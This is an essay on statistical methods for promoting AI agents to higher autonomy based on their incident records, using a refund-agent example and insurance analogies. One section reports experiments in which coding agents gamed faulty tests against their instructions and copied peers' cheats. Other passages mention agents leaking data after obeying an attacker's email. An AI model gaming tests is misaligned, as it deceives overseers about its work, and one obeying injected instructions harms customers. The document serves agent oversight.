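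Dean also describes two simpler ways to set K. An actuary can choose it by judgement, knowing that a larger K makes estimates steadier but slower to respond. Or the actuary can try several values on old data and keep the one that would have predicted best. The second method suits agents well, since an operator can use each agent's first 1,000 actions to predict its next 1,000 and check the predictions after a few weeks.

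The choice of group matters too, because the formula pulls every agent towards the group's average. A refund agent would look less risky if the company grouped it with agents that only look up orders. Padayachy, Richman and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer*, trained a neural network that does not need fixed groups. To price a car insurance policy, it uses the claims of other policies, giving more weight to similar ones and to those with more exposure. This improved predictions on French car insurance data, and the network could also price car brands that were missing from its training data. An operator with a few dozen agents has too little data for this method and must choose groups by hand.

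### How many clean actions justify promotion

An operator can ask how long an agent must work without a failure before promotion is safe, instead of estimating a rate. A common rule is ten clean approvals, or ten actions in a row that a person has approved. Taneja and Weber argue that this number is arbitrary, and they work out what it should be. Their program, the Open Agent Trust System (OATS), checks each action before the agent takes it and counts the agent's clean approvals.

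Let ε be the highest failure rate the operator will tolerate. An agent that fails at exactly this rate completes N independent actions without a failure with probability (1 − ε)^N. If that probability is small, a clean run of N actions would be surprising for such an agent, and even more so for a worse one. The operator chooses how small the probability must be, usually 5%, and calls it δ. Solving (1 − ε)^N = δ gives

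N = ln δ / ln(1 − ε), rounded up

For a tolerance of 5%, this is ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95, or 58.4, so the agent needs 59 clean actions. Solving for ε with ten clean approvals gives 25.9%. An agent that fails a quarter of the time would have a greater than 5% chance of passing the common rule.

The highest failure rate that ten clean approvals cannot rule out with 95% confidence is 25.9%. Taneja and Weber caution against reading this as the chance that the eleventh action will fail. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% had been equally likely beforehand, that chance would be 1 in 12, or 8.3%.

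They propose different tolerances for different kinds of action. The last column of the table is for a rule that resets the count to zero after every failure.

| Tolerated failure rate | Examples of actions | Clean approvals needed in a row | Average approvals for an agent failing at exactly this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Reading files, writing documentation, tests | 29 | 202 |
| 5% | Ordinary system commands | 59 | 392 |
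| 2% | Changes to business logic, merging code | 149 | 965 |
| 0.5% | None, included for comparison | 598 | 3,807 |

No number of approvals is enough for the most severe kinds of action. The software itself still uses a single threshold, ten by default, for every kind that can qualify, and Taneja and Weber acknowledge that this is the same rule they criticise.

### What the reset costs

With resets, the average number of approvals before an agent that fails at rate ε reaches N in a row is

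(1 − (1 − ε)^N) / (ε(1 − ε)^N)

To reach a threshold of 59, an agent that fails 5% of the time needs 392 approvals on average, and one that fails 1% of the time needs about 81. When Taneja and Weber tested a live agent installing skills, each installation involved about 2.7 ordinary system commands that a person would have to review. At that rate, 392 approvals would take about 143 installations. Taneja and Weber consider this bearable for frequent, low-risk actions spread over months, but not for rare ones.

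Resets also weaken the guarantee. The 95% confidence applies to a single attempt at 59 clean actions, but an agent that fails can start again any number of times. Even an agent that fails 10% of the time will eventually pass, after about 5,000 approvals on average, which would take half a year at 200 actions a week.

An operator could also decide in advance to review a fixed number of actions and allow one failure. For a tolerance of 5%, that takes 93 actions, 34 more than if no failures were allowed, but the agent does not have to start again after one failure. Taneja and Weber mention a Bayesian count that would keep the earlier history after a failure, much as the credibility estimate does. They prefer the reset for now because anyone can recompute it from the log by counting.

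### What the threshold leaves out

The calculation assumes that the actions are independent and resemble the ones the agent will take after promotion. Fifty-nine refunds for the same delayed shipment are closer to one test than to 59. Taneja and Weber therefore describe N as a minimum. The count also covers only reviewed actions, so the failure rate may be higher once promotion removes the reviewer.

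A low failure rate per action can still produce several failures over many actions. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5% that takes 1,000 actions on its own will have five failures on average, and the chance of at least one is 99.3%. Taneja and Weber advise operators to start from the number of failures they can accept over a period. Suppose the refund company wants no more than one incident a year from an agent that takes 10,400 actions a year. That is a rate of about 0.1 per 1,000, which is lower than even the careful agents achieve. An agent would need about 31,000 actions, or three years, without an incident to demonstrate that rate.

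Testing more agents raises the chance of promoting at least one wrongly. If 100 agents all fail at exactly the tolerated rate and each has one attempt, about five will pass, and the chance that at least one passes is 99.4%. Most groups will include both better and worse agents, so the number of wrong promotions may be lower. To keep the chance of any wrong promotion below 5% in the worst case, the operator could divide δ by 100. For a tolerance of 5%, each agent would then need 149 clean actions instead of 59.

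### Choosing between the estimate and the threshold

Suppose the refund company promotes agents with a rate below 0.5 incidents per 1,000 actions, so only the careful agents qualify. The length of the clean record it should require depends on what it wants to know.

| Requirement | Clean actions needed | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility estimate below 0.5 per 1,000 | About 1,700 | 9 |
| No more than a 5% chance that the agent is careless | About 2,500 | 13 |
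| Rates of 0.5 or more ruled out with 95% confidence | 5,990 | 30 |

The credibility estimate is a best guess at the incident rate, so a company can use it to predict the total number of incidents among the agents it promotes. It does not guarantee that any particular agent is careful. About 12% of the agents that reach 1,700 clean actions are careless, but the others bring the average rate down.

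The confidence threshold takes longer because it doesn't use information about the group. This delays promotion unnecessarily if the company knows its agents well, but it protects the company if it is wrong about them. Suppose the company believed that half of the agents were careless, but 90% were. Most of the agents it promoted after 1,700 clean actions would then be careless. A careless agent's chance of completing 5,990 actions cleanly in one attempt would still be only about 1 in 5,600.

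The threshold also delays careful agents. A careful agent has only a 21% chance of completing 5,990 actions without an incident. If every incident resets the count, it would need about 14,400 actions on average, or 72 weeks, to pass. A careless agent would need more than 370 years, so the test separates the two kinds very well. The credibility estimate seems the better choice for a familiar kind of agent doing familiar work, and the threshold seems better for an agent with no obvious group.

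The 95% is not the probability that a promoted agent is acceptable. That depends on how common bad agents were to begin with, which the threshold does not take into account. To estimate that probability, an operator must make an assumption about the group, as in the second row of the table.

### Why neither method can certify rare disasters

Suppose the refund company's worst fear is that an agent will send the whole customer database to a stranger. The company wants to show that this happens at most once in a million actions. By the threshold formula, it needs about 3 million clean actions, which would take one agent 288 years. A hundred agents could do it in about three years, if they were similar enough to share a record. But at a rate of one in a million, those hundred agents could still cause about one such disaster a year. In general, to show that a group of agents will cause at most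 one disaster on average over some period, the company needs a clean record from the group about three times as long as that period.

The credibility formula also fails if no agent has ever leaked the database, because every observed rate is zero and so are both estimated variances. K is then zero divided by zero, and the operator has to get the group average from somewhere other than its own log.

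Safety engineers met this problem long before AI agents. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. They calculated what an observer with no earlier knowledge of a system could conclude from a period without failures. If the system has run for time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

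t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run without failure thus has an even chance of failing before it has run for as long again. An observer would have to watch a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years, before expecting an even chance of another billion. By the same formula, a refund agent with 1,000 clean actions has a 50% chance of completing the next 1,000 cleanly. The company can raise this estimate to 65% because it already knows how its agents differ, and the formula leaves out such prior knowledge.

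Fixing each fault as it appears improves reliability less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear early and those that remain rarely cause failures and are slow to find. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a command and control system whose faults were corrected as engineers found them. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the average time the system could then run before failing. By the 130th, it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

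The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that the cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show how reliably they avoid deaths and injuries. Driving that far would have taken existing test fleets tens or even hundreds of years. They concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence.

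In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a reply on an engineering mailing list, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes. About a million miles would be enough to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars crash no more often than other cars, and 100 cars could drive that in a year. Seat belts and air bags would still keep most crashes from being fatal. This is a practical answer if driverless cars have the same mix of mild and severe crashes as human drivers. The equivalent for agents would be to count attempts to read data that the task did not require, and to rely on other safeguards to stop most of them from becoming leaks. The count would miss a disaster with no minor incidents before it, such as when an agent follows an attacker's instructions the first time it encounters them.

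Most of the confidence in a very safe system therefore has to come from evidence other than its operating record. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure but can test it for only a thousand. The observer essentially has to believe the system is that reliable before the test begins. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that it is more realistic to ask how much a driving record adds to the confidence a car's developers already had, since nobody builds such a car without precautions. Even so, the contributor found that strong claims remained hard to prove.

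The earlier confidence usually comes from experts, who can rarely be certain. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect safety arguments to keep relying on expert judgement and treat its uncertainty mathematically. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only what the expert is willing to assert and makes the least favourable assumption about the rest.

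Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a refund agent can never leak the database, but has no idea how often the agent would leak it if it could. The agent then completes 10,000 actions, almost a year's work, without a leak.

| Leak rate if the expert is wrong | Chance that the expert is wrong, after the clean record | Expected leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 actions | 0.00005% | 1 in 2 billion |
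| 1 in 10,000 actions | 0.37% | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 1 in 100,000 actions | 0.91% | 1 in 11 million |
| 1 in 1 million actions | 0.99% | 1 in 100 million |

The clean record practically rules out an agent that leaks once in 1,000 actions, but it hardly affects the chance that the agent leaks once in 100,000. The least favourable assumption is a leak about once in 10,000 actions, rare enough to have escaped notice so far but frequent enough to matter. On that assumption, the operator can claim an expected leak rate of 1 in 2.7 million actions. If the expert had been only 50% sure, the operator could claim only about 1 in 36,000 from the same record. The expert's confidence makes a 75-fold difference, so the operator should examine the reasons for that confidence at least as carefully as the log.

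In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still held that some requirements were too demanding for anyone to demonstrate before a system entered service. They also corrected readers who had inferred a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, from their earlier work. How much an engineer can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises the difficulty of demonstrating extremely high reliability by statistical testing.

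Cheaper computing has made much longer simulated tests possible. A company could run a refund agent through millions of invented requests in far less time than real customers would take to send them. Littlewood and Strigini warn that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test environment matches real conditions and whether the program that marks the results is correct. A million simulated requests are unlikely to reveal a leak that begins with a kind of email nobody thought to simulate. A restriction whose effect the company can check directly gives it better grounds for confidence. If the agent's tools can fetch only the order it is working on, the company does not need 3 million clean actions to conclude that the agent is unlikely to leak the whole database.

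## Deciding how much of the record survives a new model, a new task or a copy

Suppose a refund agent has completed 4,000 actions, or 20 weeks' work, without an incident. Its estimated incident rate has fallen from 0.85 to 0.32 per 1,000 actions. The vendor then releases a new model, and the company installs it. The log is still an accurate record of the old model's work, but that model no longer handles refunds.

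### What the record describes

Jarmak holds that a track record describes one combination of model version, prompts and harness (the software around the model), and that changing any of them reopens the question the record was meant to settle. Applied strictly, this would mean few records stay valid, because many operators edit their prompts every week. Zhang and Zhang compare several rules for when a permission should lapse. Cancelling it after any change to the agent's files catches every change but also rejects many harmless ones. Cancelling it only when the list of tools changes misses a new model, a new task or a weakened safeguard. Under their own rule, which falls between these two, a permission survives only changes agreed in advance.

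They sort the changes that matter into six overlapping kinds, which could look like this at the refund company:

| What changes | Example | Why the old record may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions or memory | The vendor's new model replaces the old one | The agent makes its decisions differently |
| Tools | The refund tool can now edit bank details | New kinds of mistake become possible |
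| Delegation | A second agent takes over the address checks | A system with no record does part of the work |
| Task | The agent pays refunds instead of drafting them | The same mistake costs more |
| Trusted sources | The agent starts saving customers' emails as rules | Customers' text can change its later behavior |
| Safeguards | The company removes the duplicate-payment check | Mistakes that the check used to stop now go through |

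Nobody has measured how often each kind of change makes an agent less safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines controlled by learned software, suggests looking at the boundaries between components. If a new component works with the others exactly as before, it may need only local checks, but a change at a boundary can undermine several safety claims at once.

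Some faults also survive a new model because the model did not cause them. One of Jarmak's coding agents kept treating an empty search result as proof that nothing existed. Rewriting its prompt cut costs by 28% on the affected tasks but did not fix the fault, because the harness accepted the empty result. This is another reason to log the cause of each incident. If the refund tool reports payments as complete too early, the incidents it causes remain relevant for as long as the company uses it.

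### Keeping, discarding or discounting the record

Shajari separates the validity of evidence from its applicability. A test of model M1 can remain genuine and up to date after M2 replaces M1, yet no longer apply to the system in use. Shajari's rule therefore requires the operator to work out the permissions again after a change, even if the agent keeps its name. The operator can restrict the agent to drafts until new evidence arrives, keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, or keep them all if the old evidence explicitly covers this kind of change. Shajari's tests in simulated trading showed that the software followed the rules, but not that the rules prevent harm.

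Keeping the whole record avoids any delay but makes the company slow to notice a bad update. After 4,000 clean actions, the agent could have one incident and its estimate would still be below the promotion limit of 0.5. If the new model made the agent careless, a second incident would typically take about seven weeks to occur.

Vendors usually present a new model as an improvement, but keeping the old model's record can be too optimistic even when the new one is certainly no worse. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an example. The assessor expects the old system to fail about once in 1,000 uses, but is unsure of the exact rate. The new system then completes 10,000 uses without a failure. If the assessor applies the same beliefs to the new system, its expected failure rate is 0.08 per 1,000. If the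 assessor assumes only that the new system is no worse, the expected rate could be as high as 0.14 per 1,000. This is because the new system might be better only if the old one had a very high failure rate. Very high rates are then impossible for the new system from the start, so the clean run is less informative because it no longer serves to rule them out.

Assessors usually can't be certain that a new system is no worse than the one it replaces. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any testing, the worst-case expected failure rate is 11%, because the new system could fail every time if either belief is wrong. Ten uses without a failure reduce the rate to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to about 0.1%, but no number of them brings it below that. A short trial after an update can therefore restore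 much of the lost confidence, but not all of it.

Discarding the record resets the agent's estimate to 0.85. The agent then needs 1,700 clean actions, or nine weeks, to qualify again. If the vendor releases a model every 13 weeks, even an agent with no incidents will spend about two thirds of its time requalifying.

**Discounting** lies between the two. Let ρ be the correlation, across agents, between their true rates before and after the update. If rates vary as much after the update as before and keep the same average, the best linear estimate gives the old record a weight of ρ × Z instead of Z. An agent whose true rate was 0.1 below average before the update would have an expected new rate ρ × 0.1 below average. For the agent with 4,000 clean actions, Z is 0.62, so the old record's weight is 0.62 × ρ.

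| Correlation ρ | Weight of the old record | Estimate after the update, per 1,000 | Clean actions needed to get below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (keep) | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.59 | about 500 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.74 | about 1,200 |
| 0 (discard) | 0 | 0.85 | about 1,700 |

The old record's weight can never exceed ρ, however long the record is. Counting each old action as half an action sets no such limit, since a million old actions would count as 500,000.

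An operator can estimate ρ from earlier updates by comparing agents' rates before and after each one, allowing for chance variation. At the first update, it has to guess ρ. The formula also does not account for a new model making every agent better or worse at once, which would change the group average.

### A worked case from driverless cars

Insurers of driverless cars have to separate the effect of a software version from that of the place where the cars drive. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, by Doyeon Jang, is the closest worked example. Jang used federal reports of 648 crashes involving Waymo's cars in four US metropolitan areas from June 2025 to April 2026. The cars had driven an estimated 116 million miles, based on totals that Waymo publishes. The reports include crashes that were not Waymo's fault, so the crash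 rates are roughly ten times the rates of liability claims.

The model is

log(crash rate) = baseline + road and weather conditions + city + software version + (city × version)

The last term allows a version to do unusually well or badly in one city. The city, version and combined effects are random effects, which means that the model estimates how widely they vary and pulls those with little data towards zero. This works like a credibility weight. Jang also calculated ordinary credibility weights for the cities, ignoring the software versions:

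| City | Crashes | Million miles | Crashes per million miles | Credibility weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply a K of about 56 million miles. Austin has by far the highest crash rate, but its record is so short that its estimate is almost the same as San Francisco's.

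To test the model, Jang left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. The models with random effects scored between −28 and −30 on a scale where higher is better, and a model with one rate for every city scored −133, mostly because it predicted Phoenix's crashes badly. Using a single rate for every city is complete pooling, although Jang writes in the abstract that partial pooling beat "no pooling". The test therefore supports allowing for differences between cities, but it does not compare borrowing from other cities with relying on a city's own record.

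Jang also tried a learned measure of how similar the cities' driving conditions are, so that San Francisco's record would count for more in Boston than in Denver. The model without any similarity measure made the best predictions. In Jang's simulations, which assumed that the learned measure was correct, about twelve cities were enough for it to beat a simpler measure in 80% of tests.

The evidence on software versions is much weaker. The reports distinguish only three versions, and one of them accounts for about 99% of the crashes. Taken literally, the estimates mean that this version crashes about 14 times as often as the one before it. But Waymo publishes its miles by city and not by version, so a version with few crashes may simply have driven very little. That makes it hard to accept Jang's view that the main version effects are adequately identified. The city-by-version effects are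 even less well identified, as Jang acknowledges. Their estimated spread is 0.28, give or take 0.19, and the model's starting assumption was 0.24, give or take 0.18, so the data barely changed it.

The forecasts for new cities show why the version matters. Jang predicts 1.18 crashes per million miles in Boston, although none of the four existing cities has a rate below 2.9. The forecasting formula leaves out the version effect. Multiplying the forecast by the main version's effect, about 6, gives 7.2, close to the rate in San Francisco, the city Boston most resembles. An operator could make the same mistake by forecasting incidents on a new task without specifying which model will do it.

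### Model versions and tasks

For agents, the task can take the place of the city:

log(incident rate) = baseline + task + model version + (task × version)

Suppose the refund company also has agents that change customers' orders, and that they had 2.0 incidents per 1,000 actions under the old model. The new model has handled only refunds so far, and the average rate there fell by 29%, from 0.85 to 0.60. The same fall would bring the rate for order changes down to 1.4. But if the combined effects of task and version varied as much as Jang's estimate of 0.28, this forecast could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, even if the company knew all the other rates exactly. The plausible range would be about 0.5 to 4.2, so the upgrade could double the incident rate for order changes while lowering it for refunds.

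The company can avoid Jang's difficulty by logging the number of actions under each version and running both versions on the same task for a while. With 50 agents on each version, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled incident rate within about three weeks, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the improvement from 0.85 to 0.60 would take about 19 weeks, and the vendor may have released another model by then. A trial of this size is useful for catching bad updates but too small to confirm modest improvements.

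### Giving old evidence less weight

Risk can change without an update, because customers, products and methods of fraud change. The credibility formula assumes constant risk, so when risks drift, actuaries can give recent claims more weight than old ones.

The refund company could do this by multiplying each agent's totals of actions and incidents by 0.948 every week before adding the new week's figures. Evidence then loses half its weight every 13 weeks. An agent that takes 200 actions a week never has an effective record of more than about 3,850 actions, so Z never rises above 0.61, and even a perfect record cannot bring the estimate below 0.33.

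The main drawback is that the company forgets rare events. After a year, an incident has a sixteenth of its original weight, which makes little sense for a serious one whose cause nobody has fixed. Ageing by the calendar also helps a bad agent that is idle, because its estimate drifts back towards the group average. Ageing by the number of actions avoids this. The company can choose the factor the same way it chooses K, by trying several values on its old logs. Gradual ageing suits gradual change but is too slow for a new model, which calls for a discount on the day it arrives.

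### Why copies are not independent evidence

If the company runs 100 copies of one refund agent, they take 20,000 actions a week between them. But the copies share the same model, instructions and tools, so their incidents can have a common cause. If every pair of actions has correlation r, the variance of the average outcome is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be for n independent actions. The effective sample size is therefore

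n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.05, 1,000 actions carry about as much information as 20 independent ones.

| Correlation r | 1,000 actions | 20,000 actions | Most that any number of actions can provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20,000 | No limit |
| 0.0001 | 909 | 6,667 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 952 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A correlation of 0.05 would be very high for rare incidents. It would mean that if one refund action caused an incident, any other would have about a 5% chance of causing one too, or 60 times the usual chance. But even a correlation of 0.001 reduces a week's 20,000 actions to the equivalent of fewer than 1,000 independent ones.

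The company can estimate r from its weekly totals. At the average rate, 100 agents have 17 incidents a week. If the incidents were independent, the standard deviation of the weekly total would be about 4. If the actual standard deviation is 12, the variance is 8.5 times as large, r is about 0.0004, and a week's work provides as much evidence as about 2,400 independent actions. This calculation treats all the extra variation as shared, so the company should first allow for known causes such as busy weeks.

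If copies tend to fail on the same requests, a large number of clean actions is less reassuring, because all the copies may fail on an unusual request that none has received yet. A single incident is also more informative, because the other copies may have the same fault.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents' records can also be correlated because agents see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents in total. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that a correct program would fail. Their instructions were not to write code for particular test cases and to report any task they could not complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

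When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a file of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence telling the teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. After a teammate's cheat appeared in the file as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

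An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheating submissions, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those submissions still cheated. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance only reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the work of six neighbors. The share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Warnings from honest agents held that share to 12%. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid did not assign the later cheating neighbors at random, so the experiments that changed only what agents saw are stronger evidence of cause.

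These results may not apply to every fleet. About 80% of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Even so, the study gives a reason not to treat a team's records as separate. The same model behaved very differently when the contents of the shared file changed, so a record made by agents working alone may not apply once they join a team. The effect also depended on what the agent carried forward. In the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had first seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Restarting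 agents without their old conversations may therefore remove much of the problem. Vaid did not test whether deleting the cheat from the shared file would stop the spread.

### When one incident should demote every copy

The refund company cannot demote all 100 agents after every incident, because with 17 incidents a week the whole fleet would always be on restricted permissions. Demoting only the agent that had the incident is also wrong if the other 99 would do the same thing. Zhang and Zhang leave permissions for whole populations of agents as an unsolved problem.

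The cause of an incident is the best guide to how many copies should lose a permission. If an agent sends customer data to a stranger because it followed instructions in an email, every copy that might read a similar email should immediately lose the ability to send such data. The potential loss is too large to wait for a second case. If an agent misreads one customer's unusual date format, the company can demote that agent and investigate. In either case, only permissions for the affected class of action need to change, so the agents can continue to look up orders.

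Replaying the incident helps when the cause is unclear. The company can give the same request to 20 copies in a test environment, with the same instructions, memory and shared files. If most repeat the mistake, the copies share the fault. If none do, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of attempts would repeat it, provided the attempts are independent. That limit may be low enough if the mistake was a wrong €20 refund, but not if it was a leak of customer data.

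Many small incidents can also reveal a shared fault before anyone finds the cause. If incidents were independent, the fleet would have 30 or more in a week only about once in seven years. After such a week, the company could put every copy back under review while it investigates. Busy weeks would need a higher limit.

A fleet-wide demotion also has to apply to actions already waiting to run. Shajari assigns a new number each time an agent's authority changes and attaches the current number to every approved action. If an agent's limit falls while a payment is in the queue, the payment software rejects the payment because its number is out of date, and the agent has to request approval again.

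A new copy should start with the estimate for its configuration, including any incidents with shared causes. This also gives an operator less reason to replace an agent to shed a bad history. After the company fixes a shared fault, it can replay the original incident and similar cases. It can then restore permissions to a few copies first, so that all 100 don't test the same repair on real customers at once.

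## Choosing the permission levels and the rules for moving between them

Once the refund company can estimate each agent's risk, it needs a rule for setting permissions based on the agent's record. Car insurers commonly move a driver one class towards cheaper cover after a year without a claim, and h classes towards more expensive cover for each claim. Actuaries write this rule as −1/+h, and *Double-Counting Problem of the Bonus-Malus System* (2019) treats it as the usual one.

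Lemaire's *Bonus-Malus Systems* (1998) lists three choices that define such a ladder: the premium for each class, the class in which new drivers start, and the rules for moving between classes. Countries have made these choices very differently. The table's figures for Brazil and Belgium come from Lemaire, those for Italy from Milliman's *Comparative analysis of bonus malus systems* (2017), and those for Luxembourg from the insurer Baloise.

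| Country | Classes | Where new drivers start, counting from the cheapest | Penalty for one claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 7 | 7th | 1 class |
| Italy | 18 | 14th | 2 classes |
| Luxembourg | 26 | 15th | 3 classes |
| Belgium | 23 | 12th or 15th | 4 classes |

Malaysia's rule is harsher than any of these. According to OpenActTexts, a driver there who makes any claim loses the whole discount and starts again from zero.

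### A ladder for the refund agents

The refund company could define its four permission levels by the largest refund an agent may pay alone.

| Level | What the agent may do without approval |
|---|---|
| 1 | Draft refunds, with a person approving every payment |
| 2 | Pay refunds up to €50 |
| 3 | Pay refunds up to €200 |
| 4 | Pay refunds up to €1,000 |

Every agent starts at level 1. An insurer can start a new driver in the middle of the ladder because the premium helps pay for a wrong guess, but the refund company collects no premium.

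Applied directly, the insurance rule would promote an agent by one level after a week without an incident and demote it by h levels after a week with at least one. A careless agent has a clean week three times in four. If h is 2, it gains 0.75 levels a week on average and loses only 0.5, so it will drift towards level 4. The gains and losses cancel when h is 3, the largest possible drop on a four-level ladder, so even the Malaysian rule would only just stop careless agents from climbing.

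Car insurers have the same difficulty. Milliman notes that a two-class penalty per accident balances the rewards for claim-free years only if a driver has an accident every third year. In a large part of the European market, there were only 6.0 claims per 100 insured cars in 2013. Lemaire calculates that at 10 claims per 100 drivers a year, the penalty for each claim would have to be eight or nine classes, a system no insurer could sell. Drivers therefore collect in the cheapest class, which held 79.3% of Italian policyholders in late 2016. Insurers then have to raise the basic premium to make up the lost income.

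If nearly all the agents are careful, nearly all of them should be at level 4, the top permission level. The company only has to worry about how many of the agents at that level are careless.

### Slower promotion instead of harsher demotion

The company can also require several clean weeks in a row before each promotion. Let q be the chance of a clean week and n the number required, with the count returning to zero after an incident or a promotion. The formula for clean approvals in a row then gives the average time to a promotion:

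(1 − qⁿ) / ((1 − q)qⁿ) weeks

An agent has an incident in a share 1 − q of those weeks, so it has (1 − qⁿ) / qⁿ weeks with incidents for every promotion. The promotions and demotions cancel when each of those weeks costs

h = qⁿ / (1 − qⁿ) levels

If demotions are larger than this, the agent drifts down, and if they are smaller, it drifts up. The calculation ignores the fact that an agent can't rise above the top level or fall below the bottom one.

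| Clean weeks required | Weeks per promotion, careful agent | Weeks per promotion, careless agent | Balancing demotion, careful agent | Balancing demotion, careless agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 19 levels | 3 levels |
| 2 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 9.3 levels | 1.3 levels |
| 4 | 4.6 | 8.6 | 4.4 levels | 0.5 levels |
| 8 | 10.1 | 36.0 | 2.0 levels | 0.1 levels |

The refund company promotes an agent one level after four clean weeks in a row and demotes it one level after a week with an incident. Because promotion is this slow, a one-level demotion is enough to pull careless agents down while careful ones still rise. An agent needs at least 12 weeks to reach level 4, and about 54% of careful agents and 3% of careless ones would get there without an incident.

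Requiring eight weeks would separate the two kinds of agent more sharply, but a careful agent would take ten weeks to regain each level it lost. Since it has an incident in two or three weeks of the year, it would spend much of the year below the level it deserves.

The company must now store a count of clean weeks as well as a level. Belgian insurers had to do something similar, because no Belgian driver could remain above class 14 after four claim-free years in a row. A driver in class 17 might move to class 16 or straight to class 14, depending on the earlier years. Lemaire handles this by splitting some classes by number of claim-free years, which raises the total from 23 to 35. Ahn, Cheung and colleagues use the same method in *Optimal relativities in a modified Bonus-Malus system with long memory transition rules* (2021) and note that Italy, Korea and Singapore also look back over several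 years. The refund ladder needs 13 states: four for each of levels 1 to 3, to count zero to three clean weeks, and one for level 4.

The Belgian rule was a concession to young drivers who had many accidents and then suddenly improved. An agent can improve just as suddenly when the company repairs a faulty tool. The ladder should therefore have a way to restore the agent's level once tests confirm the repair, rather than making it climb back one month at a time.

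### How many levels, and how long a period

A permission level is useful only if it allows something the level below does not, so a company can't add levels as freely as an insurer can split premiums. Extra levels also make it take longer to separate good risks from bad. Lemaire found that Taiwan's simple system settled completely within three years, while Belgium's 23 classes had still not fully settled after 60 years. Agents have much less time. If the vendor releases a new model every 13 weeks and the company discards the old record, an agent on the refund ladder would reach level 4 a week before it had to start again.

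Wider levels may also need a different kind of evidence. The five levels in *Soei* start with a coding agent that only suggests code, which requires no evidence. If an agent returns edits without approval at each step, every claim about its work must be verified or marked as unverified. Before an agent may release software unattended, the operator needs a signed record of how each piece was made and a mechanism that withdraws the permission if results get worse. These requirements cover risks that a longer run of clean edits would not.

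Several published designs judge agents over very short periods. One of them, *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, scores an agent over its last 50 actions. That is far too few for the refund agents, because about 99% of careful agents and 93% of careless ones would complete 50 actions without an incident. AWS also scores retries, changes in tool use and the agent's reasoning, which may reveal differences sooner than incidents do.

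*SAFEFLOW* uses the last 100 operations. It starts from a Beta(1,1) distribution, which treats every reliability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and then estimates reliability as

(1 + successes) / (2 + successes + violations)

An agent qualifies for promotion when the estimate exceeds 0.98. If every operation has the same weight, 49 successes in a row are enough, and an agent with one violation in 100 operations still passes at 0.9804. About 99% of careless refund agents would pass. The threshold suits agents that fail several times per 100 operations, and an operator with more reliable agents would need a longer window. The actual design gives more weight to operations on more sensitive information and requires a longer history for a promotion of several levels at once.

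The required period can also grow with the level. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, recommends at least three work cycles before promotion to its second tier, five before the third and eight before the fourth. If a cycle lasted a week, an agent would need at least 16 weeks to reach the top tier. This makes sense because a wrong promotion does more harm at each higher tier.

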